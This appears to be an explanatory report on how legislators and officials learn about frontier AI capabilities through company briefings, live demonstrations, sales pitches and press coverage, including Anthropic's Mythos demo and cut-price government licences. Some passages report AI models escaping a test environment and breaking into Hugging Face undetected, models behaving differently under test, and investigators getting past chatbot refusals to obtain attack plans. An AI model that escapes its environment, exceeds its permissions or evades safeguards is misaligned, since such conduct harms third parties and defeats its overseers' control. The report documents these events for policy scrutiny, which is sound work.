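# How officials learn about AI capabilities from company briefings, sales pitches and the press

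## Which officials depend on companies, and for what knowledge

Officials who make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) and national security get much of what they know about the technology from company briefings, demonstrations and sales pitches, and from press reports of company announcements. These officials are legislators, ministers, agency heads and policy aides who make or prepare decisions and cannot test an AI model themselves or have their staff do it. Examples include a defence committee member who votes on a procurement budget, a foreign ministry aide who drafts a negotiating position on AI, and an intelligence chief without technical staff who signs off a threat assessment. Engineers in government test laboratories are not included because they can test models themselves.

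### Terms and names

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, such as drafting a speech, translating a cable and looking for flaws in software. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, listed eight examples for March 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. The set changes quickly, and both companies have since released stronger models.

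Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred programming problems scored by how many the model solves. Safeguards are measures meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests or to block dangerous use. Examples include training a model to decline questions about nerve agents and filtering out answers to such questions before they reach the user. When a developer releases a model, it usually writes and publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's test results and risks.

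Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they fail to notice or cannot stop. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, uses the phrase more narrowly, for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An official who hears the phrase in a briefing has reason to ask which meaning the speaker intends.

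A vendor claim is a statement about a model's abilities or safety by the company that makes or sells it. The company is an interested source, which means it gains or loses by what the listener believes. Interested sources are often right, but the company might have had reason to say much the same thing if it were wrong.

A handful of names recur:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
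- Anthropic makes the Claude models.
- Google makes the Gemini models, largely through its laboratory Google DeepMind.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, released the Llama models.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the US government.
- METR, an American non-profit, measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own.
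- Apollo Research, based in London, tests models for deceptive behaviour.

The last four are independent evaluators: they test models and neither make nor sell them.

### How thin the staffing is

Some of the few figures on what legislators know about AI come from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most powerful systems. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes the meetings she held for the group between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the parliamentarians she met sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She estimates that 80–85% of them were "only somewhat familiar" with AI, meaning they occasionally used a chatbot for tasks such as help with a speech. Their aides knew slightly more.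 An MP typically has 3–5 staffers, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems. A devolved member has 2–4, and some peers have none.

An outsider can count the staffing numbers, but the 80–85% figure is an estimate by ControlAI, an advocacy group, from a sample it chose. García Martínez mentions no test or questionnaire behind it. She began with parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI, then wrote to others cold, and met those who accepted. The enthusiasts could push the estimate of familiarity up, while members who took the meeting because they felt lost could push it down. ControlAI also has an interest in the result, though a different one from the companies', because it exists to raise awareness and a finding that awareness is low is useful to it.

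By February 2026 the group had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians themselves and 14 to staff alone, according to García Martínez (2026) in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She says an office commonly has 2–5 people. She also quotes an American advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, about meetings in Washington. The advocate reports that one member of the House of Representatives did not know that people cannot simply inspect a large language model to see how it works, and that a district office director asked for material explaining what a data centre is. People retell such stories partly because they are memorable, and the stories don't show how many offices would have known these things.

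The record of this shortage goes back further in the United States. In testimony to a House committee, Noveck (2025) said that committee staffs were roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, and that expertise at the three bodies that advise Congress (the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office) had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Congress also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. That office had produced some 750 reports on technical subjects in 23 years and cost $22 million a year by the end, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (June 2026). The Government Accountability Office set up a technology team in 2019 to take over the work, and the team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that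 it was "better than nothing". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional aides, said that aides come to him saying "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further instructions.

Congress is trying to get more comfortable with AI, mostly as a user. Wilson (2026) told a House panel that members and staff did not yet feel confident with the technology, and proposed a new six-person office to train and help them. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service asked for $1.6 million to hire AI-focused staff and obtain a confidential model for its own work, as FedScoop (2026) reported in *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met their standards*. Aides already use chatbots for speeches, hearing questions and draft amendments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna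 pasted a chatbot's answer, time stamp included, into the public record of the annual defence bill. Such experience teaches people about AI as an office tool, and sometimes gives them a poor opinion of it, but it doesn't teach them whether a frontier model could help somebody break into a power grid.

Surveys of congressional staff cover related topics but don't show which aides depend on companies for knowledge of AI. In late 2023, the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with Congress, asked 138 senior aides about access to nonpartisan expertise within the legislative branch. *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship*, published by The Fulcrum, reports that 32% were "very satisfied", up from 12% in early 2022. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites 24% for a similar question in 2016, which suggests that satisfaction fell and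 then recovered. Time may be scarcer than expertise. In an earlier survey by the same foundation, summarised in the Benton Institute's *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis*, only 6% of senior aides were very satisfied that members had adequate time and resources to understand and deliberate on policy. None of these questions concerned AI, and pollsters who do ask aides about AI tend to ask for opinions. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, for example, reports that 57% of responding aides favoured a mix of federal and state rules, which doesn't show whether they know what a frontier model can do.

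No comparable survey of officials in defence, intelligence and foreign affairs appears to be public. The belief that they too lack technical advice is based on individual accounts and on inference from legislatures, for which there is better data.

### What developers know and officials do not

Hiring more aides would close only part of the gap, because companies hold much of the knowledge. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, explains that the US government had a direct view of earlier emerging technologies because it funded and helped to develop them, whereas frontier AI developed in private firms.

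Bengio and colleagues call the result an information asymmetry and list what a developer knows that outsiders often do not: what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on the company's internal tests. Researchers have shown that removing certain material from the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, so an official who worries about biological weapons has good reason to ask what the data contained. The official will seldom get a full answer. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold this information, such as trade secrets and security, but their silence can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

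A university cannot afford to build its own copy of a leading AI model to check the company's account of it, although in most sciences a sceptic could repeat the work. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at their recent rate of about 3.5 times a year.

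The gap between what companies and officials know is widest for models that a company uses only internally. Leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, according to Bengio and colleagues. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that these systems are hard to see because internal use leaves none of the traces that a public release does, such as customer complaints, academic testing, press coverage and analysis by competitors. Internal use may also involve versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that developers train to comply with any request. These versions can have access to the company's code and computing systems that no customer would get. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

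New laws help a little. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in September and December 2025, both provide for large developers to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper object that the summaries come without the underlying test data and that neither law includes a way to verify them. The European Union's rules leave a similar gap, since detailed reports on a model are not due until the company places it on the market. A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Energy demand code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but the department would first have to know which companies to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast these arrangements with those for nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and for medicines, where a company must file its trial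 plans before it begins.

The model a company shows an official in a briefing may be less capable than the company's best internal model, and the official has no independent way to learn by how much.

Officials have some historical reason to be suspicious of what companies say about their products. Bommasani and colleagues recall that tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm from smoking while the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt, and that ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the firm called such projections speculative. The analogy is useful but imperfect. Cigarette makers and oil companies had one obvious interest, making a danger look smaller. An AI developer may want investors and customers to think its model is powerful, and regulators to think it is safe. Even a warning about danger can make the model seem more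 capable. So an official cannot correct for the company's interest by discounting everything it says by the same amount, because the direction of the error depends on the claim and the audience.

Even full disclosure would not guarantee that officials know enough, because the company, though it knows more than they do, may not know enough itself. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and that some models act differently in tests than in ordinary use. They describe the result as an evidence dilemma for policymakers, because early action may lock in rules that do not work, and waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed.

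Governments have some knowledge that companies lack, including intelligence about hostile states and classified data on weapons. Companies need this to judge whether a model's answers would really help a weapons programme. CSET notes that the US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. But only a few specialised agencies have this expertise, and a legislator's aide cannot ask them to check a claim in a company's presentation.

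### The channels, and the evidence about them

Officials learn what companies know mainly through company briefings, sales efforts and the press. In a briefing, which may be open or classified, a developer tells officials what its models can do, often with a demonstration of a model on tasks the presenter has chosen. Sales efforts include pitches to agencies as customers, trial offers and the lobbying that accompanies them. Press coverage includes news reports and interviews with executives. Transformer describes company-sponsored briefings as filling the vacuum left by the lack of technical literacy in Congress. Several of the MPs and aides whom García Martínez met told her that technology firms often lobbied them on AI's benefits.

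The same company claim can reach officials by several of these routes. A company can announce a test result, see it reported in the newspapers that day and repeat it to a committee's staff the next. An aide who has now met the figure three times may feel that three sources have confirmed it, when all three were repeating one vendor's claim.

Officials also hear about AI from sources other than companies. MIT invited senior congressional staff to a seminar on AI in a February 2026 letter filed with the House Committee on Ethics (2026). Fellowship schemes such as TechCongress place technologists in members' offices. Some critics object that these schemes too often have links to the tech industry, as Transformer notes, though Kosar sees them as broadly positive. Advocacy groups such as ControlAI also make their case to officials.

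It is hard to establish how much company briefings, sales pitches and press coverage change officials' minds. Most of the evidence consists of cases: a hearing, a published account of a meeting, a decision that somebody later explained. Cases can show that something happened, and sometimes how, but not how often, because they become public when a participant wants to talk or something has gone wrong, and classified briefings leave no public record. Self-reports such as staff surveys and García Martínez's notes cover more people, but they record only what officials say about themselves or a briefer's impressions of a meeting. In a few experiments, researchers vary what they tell participants and measure what the participants then believe. This can separate the effect of a message from the views participants already held, but unlike officials, they have no party line to follow or upcoming vote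 to cast. Nobody seems to have asked the same officials before and after a company briefing what they think a frontier model can do, then compared their answers with independent test results.

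## Company briefings and live demonstrations

In early April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company said was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Anthropic offered it to about 40 companies and organisations. OpenAI soon followed with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a rival model for security work, and limited a more permissive version to vetted users. Over the next few weeks both companies briefed Congress and federal agencies, and OpenAI also briefed allied governments. No transcripts are public, but enough attendees spoke to reporters to give an idea of how a briefing comes about, what the company shows and what officials make of it.

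### Who asks for a briefing and who attends

Companies sometimes initiate briefings themselves. In April OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 cyber defence staff from across the federal government at an event in Washington, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. Most of the guests oversaw day-to-day security work. OpenAI also began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, so that it could vet them and sign them up for access. An agency that gets access can run the model on its own systems and compare the results with the demonstration.

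Committee staff in Congress seldom have that option. The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Committee on Homeland Security, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported. A committee aide called them "proactive engagement with these companies", which does not make clear who proposed them. Anthropic said it briefs congressional staff regularly, and OpenAI said it had held several such sessions with House and Senate committees that week, plus one at the White House. Because each company spoke alone, staff could not ask one to respond to the other's claims during the briefing. Because the briefings were classified, an aide also cannot check what she heard with a university researcher who lacks a clearance.

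Anthropic also briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies, who run their agencies' computer systems, on 7 and 8 May. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* relies on several unnamed people familiar with the sessions, who said topics varied but centred on defending against attacks by models such as Mythos. The briefings took place even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and President Trump had ordered the government to stop using its products. Anthropic was fighting the label in court, so it stood to gain if the officers came away convinced they needed Mythos.

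Companies can also choose when to brief officials. In July Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would brief the administration and lawmakers on the company's next models. Lehane said their most interesting capabilities concerned work, according to *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Altman was due to meet the Treasury and Commerce secretaries days before the administration's 1 August deadline for a voluntary process to review such models. Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* notes that OpenAI had commented on a draft of that process. Officials in those meetings would hear what the models can do from a company with its own views on how the government should review them.

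Some officials miss these demonstrations. Anthropic gave its live demonstration of Mythos to the House Homeland Security Committee on 13 May. The committee's top Democrat, Bennie Thompson, missed it, and so did Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the chairman and senior Democrat of its cybersecurity subcommittee, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Ramirez's office said that staff would give her a rundown, so she would get an aide's summary of what the company had chosen to show.

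### The Mythos demonstration and its retellings

Logan Graham and Josh Tilstra of Anthropic led the session. Graham was on the frontier red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, and Tilstra was on the national security policy staff. The public accounts of what they showed come from people in the audience and differ from one another.

An aide who asked for anonymity said members saw how advanced AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities", according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. Representative Lou Correa told POLITICO that Anthropic's staff had shown "how to break into my bank account". He said "they" could use the AI to analyse weaknesses in the code, then break in and steal. Nickel and Miller (2026) reported his comments the day after in *New era of cyber threats*. The committee's chairman,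 Andrew Garbarino, gave the strongest account at a Punchbowl News event in June. He said Anthropic told the model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts, and it "went and did it". He said the model then found the flaw again and fixed it. The House Committee on Homeland Security published his remarks in *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026).

Correa described people using the model to find a weakness they could exploit, while Garbarino described the model carrying out the whole theft after one instruction. The public record does not show which of these quite different capabilities the committee saw. The accounts also do not establish whether the bank was real. Anthropic almost certainly used a mock-up, since robbing a real bank would be a crime, but a mock-up can be anything from a faithful copy of a bank's defences to a small practice program with one planted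 flaw. Anthropic did not answer Nickel and Miller's request for comment.

An open hearing would have left a transcript. Graham had testified at one before the same committee in December 2025. The committee has since moved much of its contact with AI companies into private meetings, and a spokesperson said it did so "to allow for more substantive discussions", according to an Axios report excerpted in Briefly's *Scoop*. The same report describes the companies arranging for lower-level executives to testify in public, with closed roundtables for their leaders afterwards. Executives can discuss an unpatched flaw more freely in private, but nobody outside a closed session can quote a claim back to the company a year later.

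Press reports then added their own errors. The News International's *It's scary* (2026) retold the bank story and immediately went on to describe a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos had found in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. A reader could easily take both as equally well established, but outside engineers can examine the FreeBSD flaw because it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, while the bank break-in has no comparable public record.

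Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) credited Anthropic with showing a plan to kidnap a lawmaker. Its source, Punchbowl News, had attributed the plan only to "one unspecified model", which produced it in 30 seconds. Garbarino had told a similar story in April, after a different demonstration by a government-funded research centre, but in that account the answer took under three seconds. Raw Story seems to have conflated the two events. An aide who read only that article would believe that Anthropic's model had planned a kidnapping for Congress.

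Members quickly drew practical conclusions from the session. Representative James Walkinshaw said that it "made clear that we have entered a new era of cyber threats". Garbarino wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, to have Mythos as a defensive tool, and the anonymous aide stressed the urgency of getting such models to federal agencies. That conclusion may be right, though it also suited Anthropic, which was in a legal fight over federal use of its products. But a successful break-in is equally good evidence for restricting access to the model, so members had to rely on other beliefs, mainly about China, to reach their recommendations.

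In July, members of the committee took part in a war game that built on the demonstration. The scenario had China obtaining AI as capable as Mythos during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. It took Mythos's destructive power as given, and members practised their response to it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes Representative Michael McCaul telling participants that the committee "has been briefed extensively", by Anthropic in particular, on the destruction Mythos could cause in the wrong hands, and that China was three to five months behind. In May Garbarino had put the gap at six to 12 months. The estimate may have shrunk for good reason, since the Chinese company Moonshot had just released a model that rivalled the leading American ones, but neither man gave a source.

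### Demonstrations by people with no model to sell

Three weeks before Anthropic's visit, the same committee had invited all House members to a demonstration of AI models without safeguards. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security, gave the demonstration. It used American and foreign models but hid their names, according to POLITICO's report, reprinted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). Members could question the models, and when Garbarino asked how to kidnap a member of Congress, he got suggestions on where to look and the best places to do it.

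NCITE had also asked two kinds of model for a plan to attack the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary in Washington and harm as many people as possible. A model with its safeguards in place refused, while one whose refusal mechanism no longer worked gave step-by-step instructions. This comparison was better evidence than a demonstration of one model, because the audience could see what the safeguards prevented. Members could also ask their own questions, so the presenter did not choose every task.

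Even so, the audience could judge only whether a model answered. Representative Gabe Evans said that models without safeguards had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but building one takes much more than an answer to that question. No public account mentions anyone comparing the models' answers with what a determined person could find through a search engine. Ogles, who attended this session, said that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". That claim is easier to support because it concerns access to the models, not the quality of their advice.

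CivAI, a non-profit founded by two software engineers in 2023, mainly gives demonstrations. In its early shows, it used publicly available tools to imitate people in the audience. Josh Lowenthal, a California legislator, let it clone his voice and image for a 2025 event in Sacramento and called the result "a wake-up call for policymakers", according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. This type of demonstration has an advantage over most others because Lowenthal knows his own voice and could tell whether the clone was good.

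CivAI's later tour of Washington dealt with biological weapons, and hardly anyone in the audience could judge whether the instructions they were shown would work. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, from early 2026, describes about two dozen private showings to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees. CivAI had built an app in which two older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave what looked like detailed instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. TIME's reporter saw the app and wrote that he could not tell whether the recipes would work. Google said it had not been able to review the research and so could not verify it. In Anthropic's own trials, in which experts judge how much a model could help a novice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen below the company's threshold for danger. Siddharth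 Hiregowdara, a co-founder of CivAI, replied that independent biologists and virologists had found the steps "by and large correct".

Hiregowdara also told TIME about a meeting with senior national security and intelligence staff in a congressional office. He said the demonstration shocked them, because lobbyists from a major AI company had visited two weeks earlier and told them that guardrails prevented this kind of behaviour.

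The story comes only from CivAI, which names neither the staff nor the company. If it is accurate, the lobbyists may not have lied. AI companies had tightened the safeguards on their newest models, which resisted such misuse better, but CivAI used older ones. A lobbyist who said "our models have guardrails against this" might have meant the latest release, while the staff took the statement to cover every model the company offered. The staff could have asked which models it covered and how often the guardrails failed in testing, but they didn't know to ask until they heard from CivAI, which had a different interest from the lobbyists.

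CivAI has its own aim, which is to have AI developers held responsible for the harm they impose on others. On its website, it describes its demonstrations as "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". That claims too much, because a user can confirm that the text appeared on the screen, but needs a virologist to say whether it is correct and a laboratory to find out whether a novice could follow it.

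### What one success can prove

A demonstration proves that something is possible. If a model breaks into a system once, under conditions that the audience understands, nobody can still claim that it can't be done. This is useful to know, especially for an official who believed that chatbots only write speeches. But a demonstration doesn't establish how often the model succeeds, and a model that succeeds once may fail on most attempts.

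Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at some task, and a company's staff try it ten times while preparing for a briefing. Each attempt has a 70% chance of failing, so if the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%. The staff therefore have about a 97% chance of getting at least one success to show, although the model usually fails. The general formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n for a success rate p and n attempts, gives the figures below.

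| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A model that fails 19 times out of 20 will very probably succeed at least once in 50 attempts, and somebody can record that success and play it to a committee.

A live run is better evidence than a recording because the company risks failing in public, but it is still only one run. If the true success rate were 5%, a single live attempt would succeed one time in twenty. Statisticians conventionally rule out only rates that would make the observed result rarer than that, so at 95% confidence one success in one run is compatible with a true rate as low as 5%. The true rate may well be 90%, but one run is not enough to show that. If the model succeeds in all of k runs, the lower limit rises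 to 0.05^(1/k), which is 37% for three runs, 55% for five and 74% for ten. These limits hold only if the company shows every run and chose the task before it knew how the model would do. Public accounts of the Mythos demonstration do not give the number of attempts, either in the room or in rehearsal.

How much a model's success rate matters depends on how it will be used. A criminal who can easily try ten times may be content with a model that works 30% of the time, because he needs only one success. A water utility that wants the model to find its flaws before the criminal does needs it to work nearly every time. A low success rate should therefore worry the utility, and it should give little comfort to a bank that the criminal might target.

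Repeated attempts don't always help the attacker as much as the formula implies. Failed attempts may alert the defenders. Also, a success rate of 30% can mean that the model has a 30% chance on every target, or that it always succeeds on three targets in ten and never on the other seven. In the second case, ten attempts on the same target are no better than one. An official who hears a success rate should therefore ask whether it comes from many tries at one target or one try at each of many.

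The choice of task affects what officials see at least as much as the number of runs does. Current models do some tasks better than others, and a presenter who has spent weeks with one knows which tasks it does well. The bank break-in also suited the audience, because everybody in the room had a bank account and could picture losing the money. The UK AI Security Institute has run its own tests on Mythos, but the members who watched in May saw tasks that Anthropic had picked.

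Preparing a demonstration can take a good deal of human work that the audience never sees, such as choosing the target, setting up the software, giving the model its tools and rewriting the instructions until they work. This work is legitimate, and a real attacker would do it too, but a less skilled attacker would do it less well. The problem is older than Mythos. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small black box to the White House to brief officials. It held a dozen test tubes with the ingredients for a potential pandemic virus, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration showed that the ingredients were obtainable, but not how far a person without Casagrande's training would have got with the same chatbot.

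The Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran into the same difficulty in a more careful test. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT with two attack scenarios, one involving a bomb and the other the electrical grid. All four blocked some requests at first, but the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours. They then put together plans from the answers, outside sources and their own experience, and judged the plans largely viable. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to compare the products, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

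Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested GAO's work, described it more starkly. She said a terrorist could log on and in less than 12 hours "walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests*. She left out the outside sources and the investigators' experience. Her claim could still be true, because some terrorists are also experienced, but GAO did not test whether a novice could do it.

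Demonstrations also tend to lack a comparison. To learn what is new about Mythos, the committee would have needed to see an older model, an ordinary vulnerability scanner and a skilled human tester attempt the same break-in. If the scanner had found the flaw in a minute, the test would have shown that the bank was badly defended, whereas a flaw that only Mythos found would have given members real grounds to speak of a new era. No public account mentions such a comparison. Officials without technical training can ask for one before the meeting, along with the number of attempts and a list of what people did by hand.

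### Why officials should still take the meeting

The best argument for briefings is speed. On 7 April, at about the time Anthropic unveiled Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risks and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Waiting for a full set of independent tests would have delayed the banks' response. The precaution was also small compared with the possible loss. A bank that looks for flaws in its systems benefits from finding them, even if Anthropic had overstated what its model could do.

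This reasoning works less well for expensive decisions. In June, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for a time, according to Claims Journal. Before taking a step like that, officials need to know how often a model succeeds and what it adds to existing tools, not just that it succeeded once. Still, they have some reason to believe a company that calls its own model dangerous, because the claim may lead to controls that hurt the company's business.

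A warning is also more useful to people who can act on it. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in April that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". According to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, he said at the end of May that British banks had still not worked out access to Mythos. The banks had been hearing about the danger for weeks but could not run the model on their own systems.

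Officials can sometimes get the same information from a government agency that uses the model. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, heard about Mythos from General Joshua Rudd, who runs the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command. The NSA was running its own tests of the model. Rudd had no model to sell and his staff could choose their own tasks, so he could answer questions that Anthropic's briefers could not. Warner gave no details of the briefing, and most members of Congress don't have this access to the NSA director.

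Some information, though, is available only from the company. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Ogles and Ramirez, who had both missed the Mythos demonstration, wrote to Altman on 31 July to ask for a briefing. In their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they asked why OpenAI had seemingly failed to detect and stop the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face had begun to investigate before OpenAI got in touch, and could describe what the models did on its systems. But only OpenAI had records of what the models did before they escaped, and of what its own staff noticed and when.

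A company invited to brief officials is not obliged to answer every question. Anthropic found similar incidents in its own testing that summer, and in a follow-up letter the Office of Rep. Casar complains that the company withheld information members had requested. The letter also illustrates that even a candid company cannot disclose incidents it has not detected. By Anthropic's account, the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for roughly three months, until the company began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Anthropic therefore did not know about the incident when its staff demonstrated Mythos to the committee in May, and no question from a member could have revealed it.

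## Sales pitches, trial offers and lobbying

Companies that brief officials usually want something from them, such as a contract, public funding or a favourable rule. In the summer of 2017 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI could keep up only if the government gave it billions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that could do any mental task a person can.

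In an April 2026 New Yorker article, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that Altman made this claim at several meetings. When officials pressed him for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." After one meeting he promised an official that he would send proof, but he never sent any.

An official who looked into the claim said that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*. Futurism writes that this official concluded Altman had made it all up, while Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, writes that intelligence officials found no evidence of such a project. Kanchwala's weaker version leaves open the possibility that Altman was passing on a rumour he believed. Altman replied to the New Yorker that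 he "does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way".

China's government did publish a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a public industrial plan is very different from a secret crash programme to build AGI. Eight years later, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the story of a race to AGI between China and the United States misleading.

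OpenAI's leaders were also discussing a way to raise money by playing world powers against one another, which staff called the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma that "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". The company dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. OpenAI calls the New Yorker's description of these discussions "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Nothing published shows that Altman's meetings were part of the plan, but the claim about China would have put the same pressure on an official, because refusing the money would have been dangerous if the claim was true.

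The intelligence officials were unusually well placed to assess this pitch, because finding out what China is doing is their job. But most sales claims concern the seller's own product, which the seller knows far better than the buyer does. The pitch may also change with the audience, which an official who hears only one version can't notice. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman's recurring Manhattan Project comparison needed an opponent, which was China in national security settings and Google in corporate ones.

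### Licences for a dollar

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each for a year (GSA, 2025). The earlier price was $191 per user, or $191,000 for an agency with 1,000 users, a GSA spokesperson explained in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. OpenAI also supplied the training. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini, according to Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government*. The article describes these prices as a bid for long-term contracts. xAI followed in September with Grok at $0.42.

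A trial like this has an advantage over a demonstration because the agency's staff choose the tasks. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. An official whose staff have used a chatbot for a year knows whether it can summarise a consultation response or tidy up a memo, but she knows how often it was wrong only if somebody kept count, which is rare in ordinary office work. She has also learned little about what the same model could do for a hacker, since her staff had no reason to ask and the safeguards might have stopped them.

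The flat price of $1 per agency also hides the cost of running the tool, because an agency pays the same however much its staff use it. GSA has since announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, due to start on 1 October 2026, under which agencies will pay half the usual price per token (a fragment of text that the model reads or writes), with no minimum order. An agency's bill will then depend on how heavily its staff use the model, which agencies had no reason to track under the flat price.

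Vendors also learn from trial offers. In December 2025, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said he expected companies to set renewal prices by analysing usage during the promotion, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). He saw this as progress because agencies would at last get pricing based on facts. It also means the seller will know which agencies have come to rely on the product before it sets a price.

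Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the discounts have already cost the government its bargaining power. Staff build their projects and habits around one tool, and switching to another is a nuisance even when nothing technical prevents it. She told a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to give up her own Claude account and the projects stored there. The long-standing term for the underlying tactic in federal purchasing rules is "buying-in", which means bidding below cost in the expectation of recovering the money later. In August 2026, weeks before the first offers were due to expire, most renewal terms were still not public.

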